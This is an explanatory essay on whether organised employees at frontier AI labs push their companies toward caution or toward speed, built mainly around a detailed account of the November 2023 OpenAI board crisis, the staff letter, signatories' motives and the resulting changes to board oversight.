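# Whether Organised Staff at Frontier AI Labs Would Push for Safety or for Speed

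## What does it mean for organised staff to push for safety or for speed?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. They depend on researchers and engineers who are hard to replace, and when those employees act together they can sometimes change what their employer does. Several writers on AI governance want employees to use this power to restrain the labs. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that governments often have more reason to rely on powerful AI companies than to restrain them, and looks to the companies' workers to provide some of that restraint.

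The best-known use of this power seems to have favoured speed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated him and resigned (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). Altman was back within days. The directors owed their duty to a nonprofit mission, not to shareholders, and one of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reportedly thought Altman was bringing technology to market too fast.

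The episode looks like a workforce overruling a safety-minded board, although the board may not have dismissed Altman over safety. A committee of the successor board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the dismissal came from a loss of trust in Altman and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But the loss of trust may have been partly about safety. Piedmont Exedra reported that Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

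### Size, direction and the baseline

How much staff can change is a separate question from which way they would change it. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (October 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely reported another case of OpenAI staff prevailing over an executive. An executive's retreat is good evidence that staff have power, but it is evidence about safety only if we know what the executive had wanted to do.

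Most writing on the subject concerns how much power staff have, and in particular how long it will last. The LessWrong post *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that a threat to leave works only while demand for talent far exceeds supply, and estimates that safety researchers will remain scarce for only perhaps 12 to 18 months, because AI is taking over more of the work. Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, expects staff to lose their leverage once AI systems can fully automate AI research. This automation has already begun. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If staff have little time left to use their power, it matters more whether they push for safety or for speed, because they may not get a second chance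 if they choose wrongly.

Direction means whether staff pressure makes a company act more cautiously or more quickly than the baseline, which is what management would have done without that pressure.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a new model ready, and most of the staff at each company sign the same letter asking for three months of outside testing before release. Alder's managers had planned to release after two weeks. Birch's managers had planned six months of testing, and many of Birch's staff signed because they thought that was too long. If both companies agree, Alder releases its model about eleven weeks later than planned, and Birch releases three months earlier. The same demand therefore pushes for safety at Alder and for speed at Birch. At a third company, where managers had already planned three months of testing, the letter changes nothing even if every employee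 signs it.

In real cases, it is harder to see the baseline, meaning what managers would have done without staff pressure. In July 2026 lab employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by the following day more than 1,200 staff had signed, including senior executives. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and the company issued its own statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, accepting that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Where managers already favour what staff ask for, the signatures are evidence of what staff think but only weak evidence that staff changed anyone's position.

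The difficulty in November 2023 was different because OpenAI's leadership had split. The board wanted Altman gone, while the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, pushed to rehire him. Since the board held the legal authority, the sensible baseline is what OpenAI would have done under the leader the board chose, which nobody can now observe.

### Four things staff may mean by safety

Employees who say they want more safety may be asking for any of the following.

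1. A slower pace. Pacing is deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI advances, which includes slowing it. The July 2026 statement belongs here, although its signatories asked for the ability to slow and not for an immediate slowdown.
2. Limits on use. Staff may accept the technology and object to a customer or a purpose. Google DeepMind employees in the UK, who voted to unionise in spring 2026, wanted Google to commit not to develop technology whose primary purpose is to injure people, as Lovely recounts.
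3. Stronger oversight and disclosure. The same DeepMind staff wanted an independent ethics body. At OpenAI, three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed wrote to its oversight committees in October 2026 to defend open internal debate and collaboration with outside experts. In that letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also credit Wang with coining the term "pacing".
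4. More safety research, meaning more people, computing power and time for the work of making models reliable and controllable.

A workforce can favour one of these and oppose another. An engineer may refuse to work on weapons and still want the next model released quickly. Safety research can even bring a release forward, because customers will pay for a model that behaves predictably and managers will hesitate less to release it. Lovely, who is sympathetic to the organisers, makes a similar distinction. He thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their bosses sign a Pentagon contract, but does not expect them to turn the companies away from their main goal. If staff block a military contract, that is therefore poor evidence that they would, or could, slow the next model's development.

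### Slowing alone and slowing together

A demand for a slower pace also comes in two forms. In a unilateral slowdown, one company slows down while its rivals do not. In a coordinated slowdown, all the leading companies slow down together under an agreement or a rule.

Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab may prefer that everyone slows down rather than that everyone races. But a lab gains by racing if the others slow down, and it gets left behind if it slows down while the others race. So without some means of binding them all, they all race. "Pacing the Frontier" follows this reasoning and cites "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab can slow down alone.

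An employee can thus sincerely support a coordinated slowdown and still oppose a unilateral one at their own company. The motive may be commercial, or it may be safety, if the employee believes a less careful rival would take the lead. Direction, as defined above, doesn't depend on motive, so staff who talk their managers out of slowing down alone have pushed their company toward speed.

Management can hold the same pair of views. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own and that most such measures have to apply across the industry. On that reading, Anthropic employees who ask for a coordinated slowdown are largely agreeing with their employer, while employees who asked for a unilateral one would be pushing it toward caution.

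### The argument so far

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) makes the fullest case that staff power can promote responsible development. It starts from the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (trying to change it from within). Voice is more effective when exit would hurt the organisation. Bargaining power is the ability to harm the other side if it fails to agree, while avoiding or withstanding harm to oneself. AI researchers were strong by that measure. They were hard to replace, a company could not carry on with a skeleton crew, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Low union membership and non-disclosure agreements weakened their position.

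Belfield's leading example is Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract at Google. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April 2018, and in June Google announced it would not renew it. Belfield attributes such successes to scarce talent and a coherent shared culture, and leaves open whether either would last.

The paper is persuasive about how much power organised staff have, but offers less on whether they would use it to push for safety or for speed. Its examples of employees forcing their own company to act concern military contracts, censorship and sexual harassment, not how fast to build more capable models. Its "AI community" also includes academics, students and campaigners, whose views may differ from those of lab employees.

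In an appendix to the paper, Belfield treats employees as veto players, a term from political science for actors who must agree before the status quo can change. In the dispute over autonomous weapons, the status quo was that most AI researchers did not work on them, so a veto favoured restraint. The idea gives less reason for hope at a frontier lab, where the status quo is rapid development. Staff with a veto could block a board that wanted to slow down as readily as a manager who wanted to cut corners.

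*Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, proposes that people worried about AI risk help found a union of AI workers. Its distinctive argument is that unions often bargain with several employers at once, so a strike across many labs might produce the coordinated slowdown that no single company will attempt.

The first commenter to object did not think it obvious that AI workers want more caution than their bosses and shareholders, and called this the main crux. The commenter added that a union slightly more cautious than management but less cautious than policymakers could still do harm by lobbying against regulation. Another commenter, who had discussed the idea with a couple of people in labs, thought many engineers might want to go as fast as their leaders or faster, because they were excited about the work, wanted to change the world, or held equity.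 Elsewhere on the forum, a commenter who had talked with employees at major labs judged them less concerned about safety overall than their management. Someone else compared a future AI union to police and fossil fuel workers' unions, which serve their members, and expected it to want aggressive commercialisation.

One defender of the idea argued that a company's managers capture much of the gain from a powerful system while everyone shares the risk, and that workers without stock options stand closer to the public's position. The defender of the original post knew of no union that had ever prioritised acceleration. The reply was that workers commonly act on dangers to themselves and much more rarely on harms to outsiders, such as air pollution. The defender also argued that workers' views matter less than they seem to, because a company that has to bargain with a union will be more cautious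 than one that does not. This is partly right, since negotiation takes time. But a bargain usually falls between what the two sides want, so if staff want to go faster than their managers, bargaining will usually produce a faster pace than the managers would have chosen alone.

All of these are opinions based on a handful of conversations and on analogies with other industries. They need testing against what lab staff have done.

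Discussion on LessWrong, a neighbouring forum, has focused more on practical obstacles. US labour law obliges employers to bargain over wages, hours and conditions of employment, which probably excludes most decisions about what to build and when. One writer there suggested that employees publicly pledge to resign together if their company crossed agreed red lines. A commenter could not imagine many employees signing, because resigning would mean giving up too much unvested stock.

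### What staff own, and who governed OpenAI in 2023

The labs pay people partly in that stock. Equity means shares, or rights to a share of profits, and employees typically earn it in stages over several years. If they leave, they usually lose the unvested part, which they have not yet earned. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been private companies, so their staff could not sell on a stock exchange and have had to wait for a tender offer.

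In securities law, a tender offer is an offer to buy a substantial part of a company's securities at a fixed price for a limited time, which each holder can accept or refuse, according to the US regulator's investor guide *Tender Offer*. NASPP's *What Is a Tender Offer?* (2024) describes the private-company version as an organised sale in which employees and early investors can sell to new investors or to the company itself. Start-ups use these sales to keep talented people without going public, as Fortune (2025) noted when OpenAI opened one to current and former employees with at least two years' service. By mid-2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which paid its employees more than US$9 billion, according to HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*. Anthropic ran its first tender offer in May 2025 and in October 2026 filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026),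 the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff held stakes with capped returns. They have held ordinary stock only since a reorganisation in October 2025, which OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out. OpenAI (2019) describes the earlier arrangement, a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, which for the first investors was 100 times the money they put in. Anything above the limit went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where the mission and the interests of investors or employees might conflict. Everyone who held a stake signed an agreement that the mission came first, even at the expense of that stake. The operating agreement, which the campaign Not For Private Gain quotes,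 likewise put the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by Fan and Nguyen, notes that the stated reason for placing a nonprofit over a business was concern about AI safety.

Under the arrangement, no investor could vote a director out, and Microsoft had no board seat despite having invested $13 billion. But the arrangement gave the directors no leverage over employees who were prepared to leave, and Microsoft was publicly offering to hire those employees.

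## What did OpenAI's staff demand in November 2023, and why did the board give way?

Four directors voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo (who runs the question-and-answer site Quora) and Helen Toner (of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). They relied partly on a report that Sutskever had prepared at the other directors' request. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), he accused Altman in the report of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The only reason the directors gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

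### From Friday to Tuesday

The best record of the next five days comes from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company, Altman and Microsoft. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. The record is partial because Musk's lawyers chose which exhibits to file, but the emails and text messages are dated, often with exact times.

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her as interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon on Friday, California time, and announced it immediately. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, from the board. Microsoft learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. By Friday night, Brockman, head of research Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had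 resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too.

On Saturday morning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman that he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him, and were ready to file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

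Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate his return. The board refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch (Fox Business, *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*). Late that night Microsoft (2023) announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join it to lead a new research team. Nadella also said in the statement that he looked forward to working with Shear, so Microsoft was keeping open the option of working with either man.

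The staff letter appeared on Monday morning, but the board did not give way that day. On Tuesday 21 November, Altman, Microsoft's executives and the directors bargained over who would sit on a new board, and that night OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back.

Employees were therefore promising to resign before Microsoft had offered them anything. Nadella told the court that he made the offer because he expected them to leave in large numbers and didn't want recruiters to poach them, as Luciano-Adams reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026). The offer gave employees another place to work, but it did not start the revolt.

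### What the letter said

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* prints the full letter. The signatories begin by saying that OpenAI has developed the best models, built products that millions of people use, and done work on AI safety and governance that "shapes global norms". They then accuse the board of putting all this at risk by the way it dismissed Altman and removed Brockman.

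Most of the letter is about how the directors behaved. The signatories complain that the board

- never gave any written evidence for its allegations, although OpenAI's executives asked repeatedly for specific facts;
- negotiated in bad faith;
- replaced Murati within two days of appointing her, against the company's interests; and
- lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI.

The staff did not argue that Altman was innocent of the board's allegations, and could hardly have done so, since the board had not told them what the allegations were.

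The signatories also claim to be defending OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They say the board "undermined our mission and company" and that they cannot work for people who lack "care for our mission and employees". Each time they cite the mission to support their own case, they pair it with the company or its staff, as though harming one would harm the other.

The board did not accept that pairing. The letter's signatories report that the directors told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Toner later confirmed the substance of the remark. She said an OpenAI lawyer had told her that the dismissal might bring the company down, and that she would breach her legal duties as a director if she did not resign at once. Toner called this an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI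 board members replaced*) and answered that even the company's destruction might fit the mission. According to The Decoder, she reasoned that the nonprofit's mission did not by definition depend on the business it owned.

Toner's answer was a sound reading of OpenAI's operating agreement, which put the mission first, but it was a disastrous thing to tell executives whose colleagues were deciding whether to resign. The signatories quoted it without the lawyer's warning that had prompted it, so she seemed indifferent to whether the company survived.

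The signatories ended the letter by demanding that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then resign. Taylor was a former Salesforce executive, and Hurd was a former Republican congressman who had sat on OpenAI's board until earlier that year. Otherwise, the signatories wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for every OpenAI employee. In the next sentence, they wrote more firmly that they would take this step "imminently" unless the board complied. A signatory could therefore later claim either to have promised to leave or to have said only that they might.

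The letter mentions no model release, research plan or pace of development, and it mentions safety only once, in the opening list of achievements. It does not indicate whether Altman wanted to move faster or slower than the board. The board's side did not describe the dispute as one about speed either. According to CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated*, Shear said that the board had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety". Toner wrote after stepping down that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work. Sutskever's report shows that safety was among the directors' concerns, but they did not make that case to the staff. The letter alone cannot show that the signatories, in choosing between two sets of leaders, were also choosing how fast OpenAI should move.

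### Who signed

The journalist Kara Swisher posted a count of 505 signatures on Monday morning. By the afternoon there were more than 700, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* 747 by the end of the day.

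Most outlets put OpenAI's headcount at about 770. By that count, the share of staff who had signed rose from 66% in the morning to 97% by night, leaving 23 people who had not. Some reports used a smaller headcount, which would make the share higher. It is hard to think of a workplace petition that a higher share of staff signed, and very few strikes have higher participation.

Murati signed, although the board had made her chief executive three days earlier. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, she testified that Altman had set executives against one another and undermined her in her job. But she also said that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. During the crisis, Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good direction or a bad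 one, and she replied that it was "very bad", according to trial evidence quoted by Fortune (2026).

In June 2026 Murati told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Toner testified that Murati had instead been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own choice would decide it. If Toner is right, the board lost its best chance of keeping the staff when it failed to persuade Murati, whom it had chosen to lead them.

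Sutskever also signed, even though he had written the report against Altman, voted for the dismissal, and still sat on the board whose resignation the letter demanded. He apologised publicly the same day, saying that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. People familiar with the situation told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that staff had pressed him all weekend to change his position. Asked in court in 2026 why he had done so, Sutskever said he had feared that the instability would destroy the company, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He did not say that he had come to trust Altman. His signature and Murati's are good evidence that people near the top expected OpenAI to collapse, but much weaker evidence that they thought the board had been wrong about Altman.

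### Why the threat worked

A threat to resign is effective only to the extent that the other side believes people will carry it out. OpenAI's staff could hurt the company by leaving, but ordinarily they would have had no protection against their own losses. They stood to lose their unvested stock, and their vested stock might be worth little once everyone else had left too.

Microsoft's offer provided most of that protection. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and unvested equity. The signatories probably did not know that figure, and Microsoft's promise of jobs, made over a weekend, was not a contract. But they knew that one of the world's richest companies had publicly hired their leaders and said it had room for everybody. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also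 offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers who joined his company, and an investor said that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff.

The most direct evidence from inside the board is Toner's testimony at the 2026 trial. She said that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and all the other employees "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She also said that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, which gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back. Toner has an interest in explaining why she gave in, and the jury did not have to decide whose version of the week was right, because it rejected Musk's claims as brought too late. But her account fits the order of events and what Sutskever and Murati said they feared.

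The offer made the threat believable and also changed what would happen if the staff carried it out. Before Sunday night, a director who took the mission seriously could have reasoned that an OpenAI without Altman, or even no OpenAI at all, was better than an OpenAI under a chief executive the board could not trust. That argument is much weaker if the same people carry on the same work at another company. Microsoft already held a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers. If the staff had moved there, the directors would have kept control of a nonprofit with a nearly empty company beneath it, while Altman ran the research inside a business that answered to shareholders. The political scientist Sarah Kreps said at the time that OpenAI would become a shell of what it had been and that its tools would come out of Microsoft instead. This reasoning is the most likely meaning of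 Toner's remark about the mission, though she did not spell it out in her reported testimony.

Investors pushed in the same direction, but had less power than the headlines suggested. Venture capital firms explored suing the board, and Thrive Capital led an effort to bring Altman back. Within a day of Shear's appointment, Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on him to quit. But these firms had no control over the company, as Mathews explained in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (2023), and the two people who told her about a possible lawsuit could not say what it would allege. The value of the investors' stakes depended on the staff staying. If Altman's team took up Microsoft's offer, the other investors would be left with stakes in whatever remained, so they had a strong reason to want him back at OpenAI. A pending sale of employee shares, which valued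 the company at $86 billion, was also likely to fail without him.

The board made this pressure harder to resist by explaining so little. It had a written case against Altman but did not show it to the people who were asking for one. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, wondered whether jealousy was behind the dismissal, and called the affair "amateur city". Even Shear, whom the board had just appointed, said publicly that it had handled the removal very badly and promised to hire an independent investigator.

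So staff who had worked with Altman for years had to weigh what they knew of him against one sentence about candour. Some might have stayed if they had read Sutskever's report, though nobody can say how many. Sutskever said in a deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. If the board shared that expectation, it would have seen little need to prepare an explanation.

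The directors also looked for another way to resolve the crisis. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic's people in charge. The other directors were much more open to this than he was, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost immediately.

Even so, on Monday night, with 747 names on the letter, the board was prepared to test whether employees would really quit, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations. The test never came, and Altman later told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. Pachocki and the other researchers who had resigned on Friday came back. The episode therefore shows what a believable threat from nearly all staff can achieve, but not how many would have left. Losing even a few dozen of the researchers who knew how to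 train the next model would have done serious damage, and some of them had already resigned once.

### What happened to the board

The staff got most of what they had asked for, though not all of it.

| Demand in the letter | Result |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chair and the economist Larry Summers joined; Hurd did not |
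| Altman reinstated | He returned as chief executive, at first without a seat on the board |
| Brockman reinstated | He returned to help run the company, without his seat on the board |

OpenAI also made two commitments that the signatories had not asked for. The new directors agreed to commission an outside review of the dismissal, which WilmerHale carried out, and the company announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

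Microsoft also had a say in choosing the new directors, which the staff had not asked for. On Tuesday, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, to ask about possible names. Nadella answered "No" to one candidate, and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to another. Smith thought it too risky to have Altman's future depend on Summers, whom he considered mercurial, but Altman was willing to accept him and Microsoft went along. GeekWire describes the arrangement as close to a shadow veto. Taylor pointed out in court that the outgoing board formally appointed its successors, but by then its members were negotiating the terms of their own departure.

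Musk's lawyers argued that people with expertise in AI safety and governance had been replaced by people who would protect Microsoft's investment. Nadella's testimony partly supports them. He said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he did not think the problem was safety and thought OpenAI needed a board mature enough to keep the company from collapsing. It is harder to establish that the new directors would protect Microsoft's investment, because a director with a business background may still take safety seriously, and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat. The board's membership has also kept changing. Altman rejoined it in March 2024, Summers resigned in November 2025, and by May 2026 the nonprofit's board had eight members, including Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee.

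The immediate effect on oversight was nonetheless large. The nonprofit's strongest power over the business was the power to dismiss its chief executive, and three of the four directors who tried to use it lost their seats within a week. The chief executive they had dismissed helped choose the directors who would oversee him next. Any later board would know that a chief executive with the support of the staff and Microsoft could survive a unanimous vote against him.

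The signatories had asked for independent directors and a "qualified board", and many may have believed they were replacing poor supervision with better, so we can't conclude that they wanted weaker oversight. But by insisting that every director leave, they made it likely that the safety specialists would leave too, whatever the signatories thought of safety. Altman, Microsoft and the departing directors negotiated the details of the replacement, and most of the 747 signatories had no part in those talks.

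The effect on pace is less certain than the effect on oversight, because it depends on what Shear would have done. He had committed to the partnership with Microsoft on his first full day in the job, which does not suggest that he planned to halt OpenAI's commercial work. When Altman returned, he praised Shear's dedication to AI safety. Under Shear, OpenAI might have released its models more slowly, or it might have lost its best researchers to Microsoft, which would then have set the pace.

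## Did staff sign the 2023 letter because they wanted more speed?

Some employees may have signed because they preferred Altman's pace, regardless of the pace Shear would have set. Only a handful of the 747 signatories have publicly explained why they signed. The best accounts are sworn testimony from the 2026 trial, though the witnesses were recalling a weekend two and a half years earlier. They also had reason to choose their words carefully, since it is easier to tell a jury that you feared for the company than that you wanted the money or found the board too cautious.

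### Money and the pending share sale

When the board dismissed Altman, investors led by Thrive Capital had a tender offer open for OpenAI employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December and the investors had not yet wired any money, according to Fortune (2023), which judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. Thrive had put it on hold within hours of the dismissal and suggested that it would pay employees only if Altman returned.

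According to The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Split equally among 770 employees, that would be about $1.3 million each. The actual split would have been very unequal, and other shareholders could sell too, but many employees stood to make millions.

Moving to Microsoft might have made up the loss, but slowly. In *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, the research firm SemiAnalysis guessed at the time that Microsoft would replace key employees' "now worthless" profit units with its own shares, in packages of $10 million or more for people who had been at OpenAI for several years. But those shares would have vested over years, whereas the tender offer would have paid out within weeks. For an employee with a large stake, the best financial outcome was for Altman to return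 to OpenAI, which explains why people would threaten to leave for Microsoft while hoping to stay.

Toner said in May 2024, on The TED AI Show episode *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, that some employees went along because they were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer. She attributed others' support to love of their team, fear for their jobs or belief in their work. A retrospective account excerpted on Slashdot likewise says that "some employees" feared losing millions.

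Money is a poor explanation for the first resignations. Brockman and the researchers who resigned on Friday night risked their own stock when they had no offer from Microsoft. Wanting to sell shares in December is also different from wanting faster development. An employee who needed the sale to go through had reason to support any chief executive the buyers would accept, including one who meant to test models for longer, and in November 2023 the buyers wanted Altman.

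### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

The sworn testimony points most consistently to fear that the company would collapse. Murati told the court that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had worried about the company "completely blowing up" (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). She has since founded her own AI company and criticised Altman in the same testimony, so her explanation is more believable than it would be from a loyal deputy. Sutskever gave nearly the same reason under oath.

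Toner thinks this fear rested on a false choice. She said on The TED AI Show that people inside the company heard very early that either Altman would return immediately, with no accountability and a board of his choosing, or OpenAI would be destroyed. The eventual settlement was neither of these, as she pointed out, but the staff could not have known on Monday that the negotiators would reach it, and their own letter was making OpenAI's destruction more likely.

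Each new signature increased the danger to OpenAI. An employee who opened the letter when it had 100 names could decline and expect the company to carry on. Once it had 600, an employee who declined faced staying at a company that most colleagues had threatened to leave, with stock that might soon be worth very little. The surest way to save the company was then to help make the board give in quickly. Even employees with a mild preference for Altman, or none, therefore had more reason to sign as the day went on.

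Some signatories feared OpenAI's collapse because of what it would mean for safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she expected Microsoft to care less about safety. The letter threatened that its signatories would move to Microsoft, so she was betting that the board would give way. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and criticism of Microsoft suited their case, but a safety researcher's support for Altman's return was less useful to them.

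The rest of her testimony suggests that she did not want OpenAI to go faster. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that the mission had drawn her to the company and that she had watched it shift from research towards commercial products. After Altman's return, she worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She left after learning at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of AGI.

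### Anger at the dismissal, and loyalty to Altman

Early on Saturday morning, an internal memo attributed Altman's removal to a "breakdown in communication", not "malfeasance", The Information reported. An employee who read it could reasonably conclude that the board had thrown the company into crisis over something minor. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the board explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

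The executives said in their ultimatum that an explanation from the board was one of the things they would accept. People determined to have Altman back whatever he had done would have had no use for one. The executives may not have meant it, but Murati testified that she kept pressing the directors for their reasons, which suggests that she at least wanted to hear them.

Toner made some of those reasons public six months later on The TED AI Show. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. A cautious employee would have cared a great deal about the last complaint, but the board had not shared it with staff in November 2023, so we can't infer from their signatures that they were indifferent to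 it.

Loyalty is the most natural explanation for Friday night's resignations, which came too early to be caused by pressure from a mass petition. Altman has also said that he approves every hire at OpenAI himself, so he had helped choose the workforce. But loyalty is a weak explanation for some of the most prominent signatures. Murati had helped document Altman's conduct before the dismissal, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts, and Sutskever had written the case against him. Toner said that two executives told the board in October that they could not trust Altman, used the phrase "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots to support their account. She added that both have since played down what they said.

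### Pressure to sign, and the Microsoft bluff

In December 2023 Business Insider interviewed current and former OpenAI employees about the letter. According to Wccftech, some said they had felt pressure to sign, a former employee called the plan to join Microsoft a bluff, and staff were relieved that they did not have to go. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that they did not want to move because they saw Microsoft as more bureaucratic and less dynamic than OpenAI and expected to lose money.

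Other evidence supports what they said about pressure. Colleagues called and messaged some employees who hesitated, pleading with them. McCauley testified that others had told the board that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup." Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on superalignment, OpenAI's programme for controlling AI systems more capable than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had refused to sign "despite pressure to do so".

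Anyone who thought Altman would win also had to consider what he might do afterwards. Toner said that employees who had seen him retaliate against critics were afraid to oppose his return. Aschenbrenner told Patel that before OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, a lawyer asked him whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company and what he had done during the board crisis. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking, and he has an obvious interest in suggesting another reason. But if the company did ask those questions, employees were right to think that someone might remember who hadn't signed.

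Pressure from colleagues explains the last 200 signatures better than the first 200. Staff who were still undecided on Monday afternoon belonged to a small and shrinking group. But colleagues could press them only because hundreds of people had already signed, and many of those people must have had other motives.

The bluff also affects how much we can infer from a signature. Signing created no legal obligation to leave, and an employee who thought the board would give way could sign with almost no risk, while refusing looked riskier. Because signing was the easy choice, employees would have signed for many different reasons.

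### Did anyone sign for speed?

Some staff probably did. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, an article in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, describes the company Altman had built by 2023 as one that "placed a premium on speed". After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI released plugins that connected the chatbot to the wider internet, and it aggressively courted outside developers. Employees knew what kind of leader they were asking for. Those who complained that Microsoft was bureaucratic presumably liked working somewhere that moved quickly.

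But Platformer also reports that the change gave many people in the company "whiplash". If nearly everyone signed, many who disliked the pace must have signed too. An engineer can also resent Microsoft's layers of management and still want outside experts to test the next model for safety.

Altman would go on leading much the same research team whether he moved to Microsoft or returned to OpenAI, so the staff's choice on Monday was not clearly between a fast leader and a slow one either. If the board held firm, he would work at Microsoft without a nonprofit above him, whereas if it gave in, OpenAI's nonprofit board would still have the formal power to dismiss him. Someone who cared only about safety could therefore prefer that he return to OpenAI, as Campbell did, while someone who cared only about speed might have welcomed Microsoft's money and computers. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft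 to design the team's pay so that it would "accelerate", but the employees who spoke to Business Insider did not want to move there.

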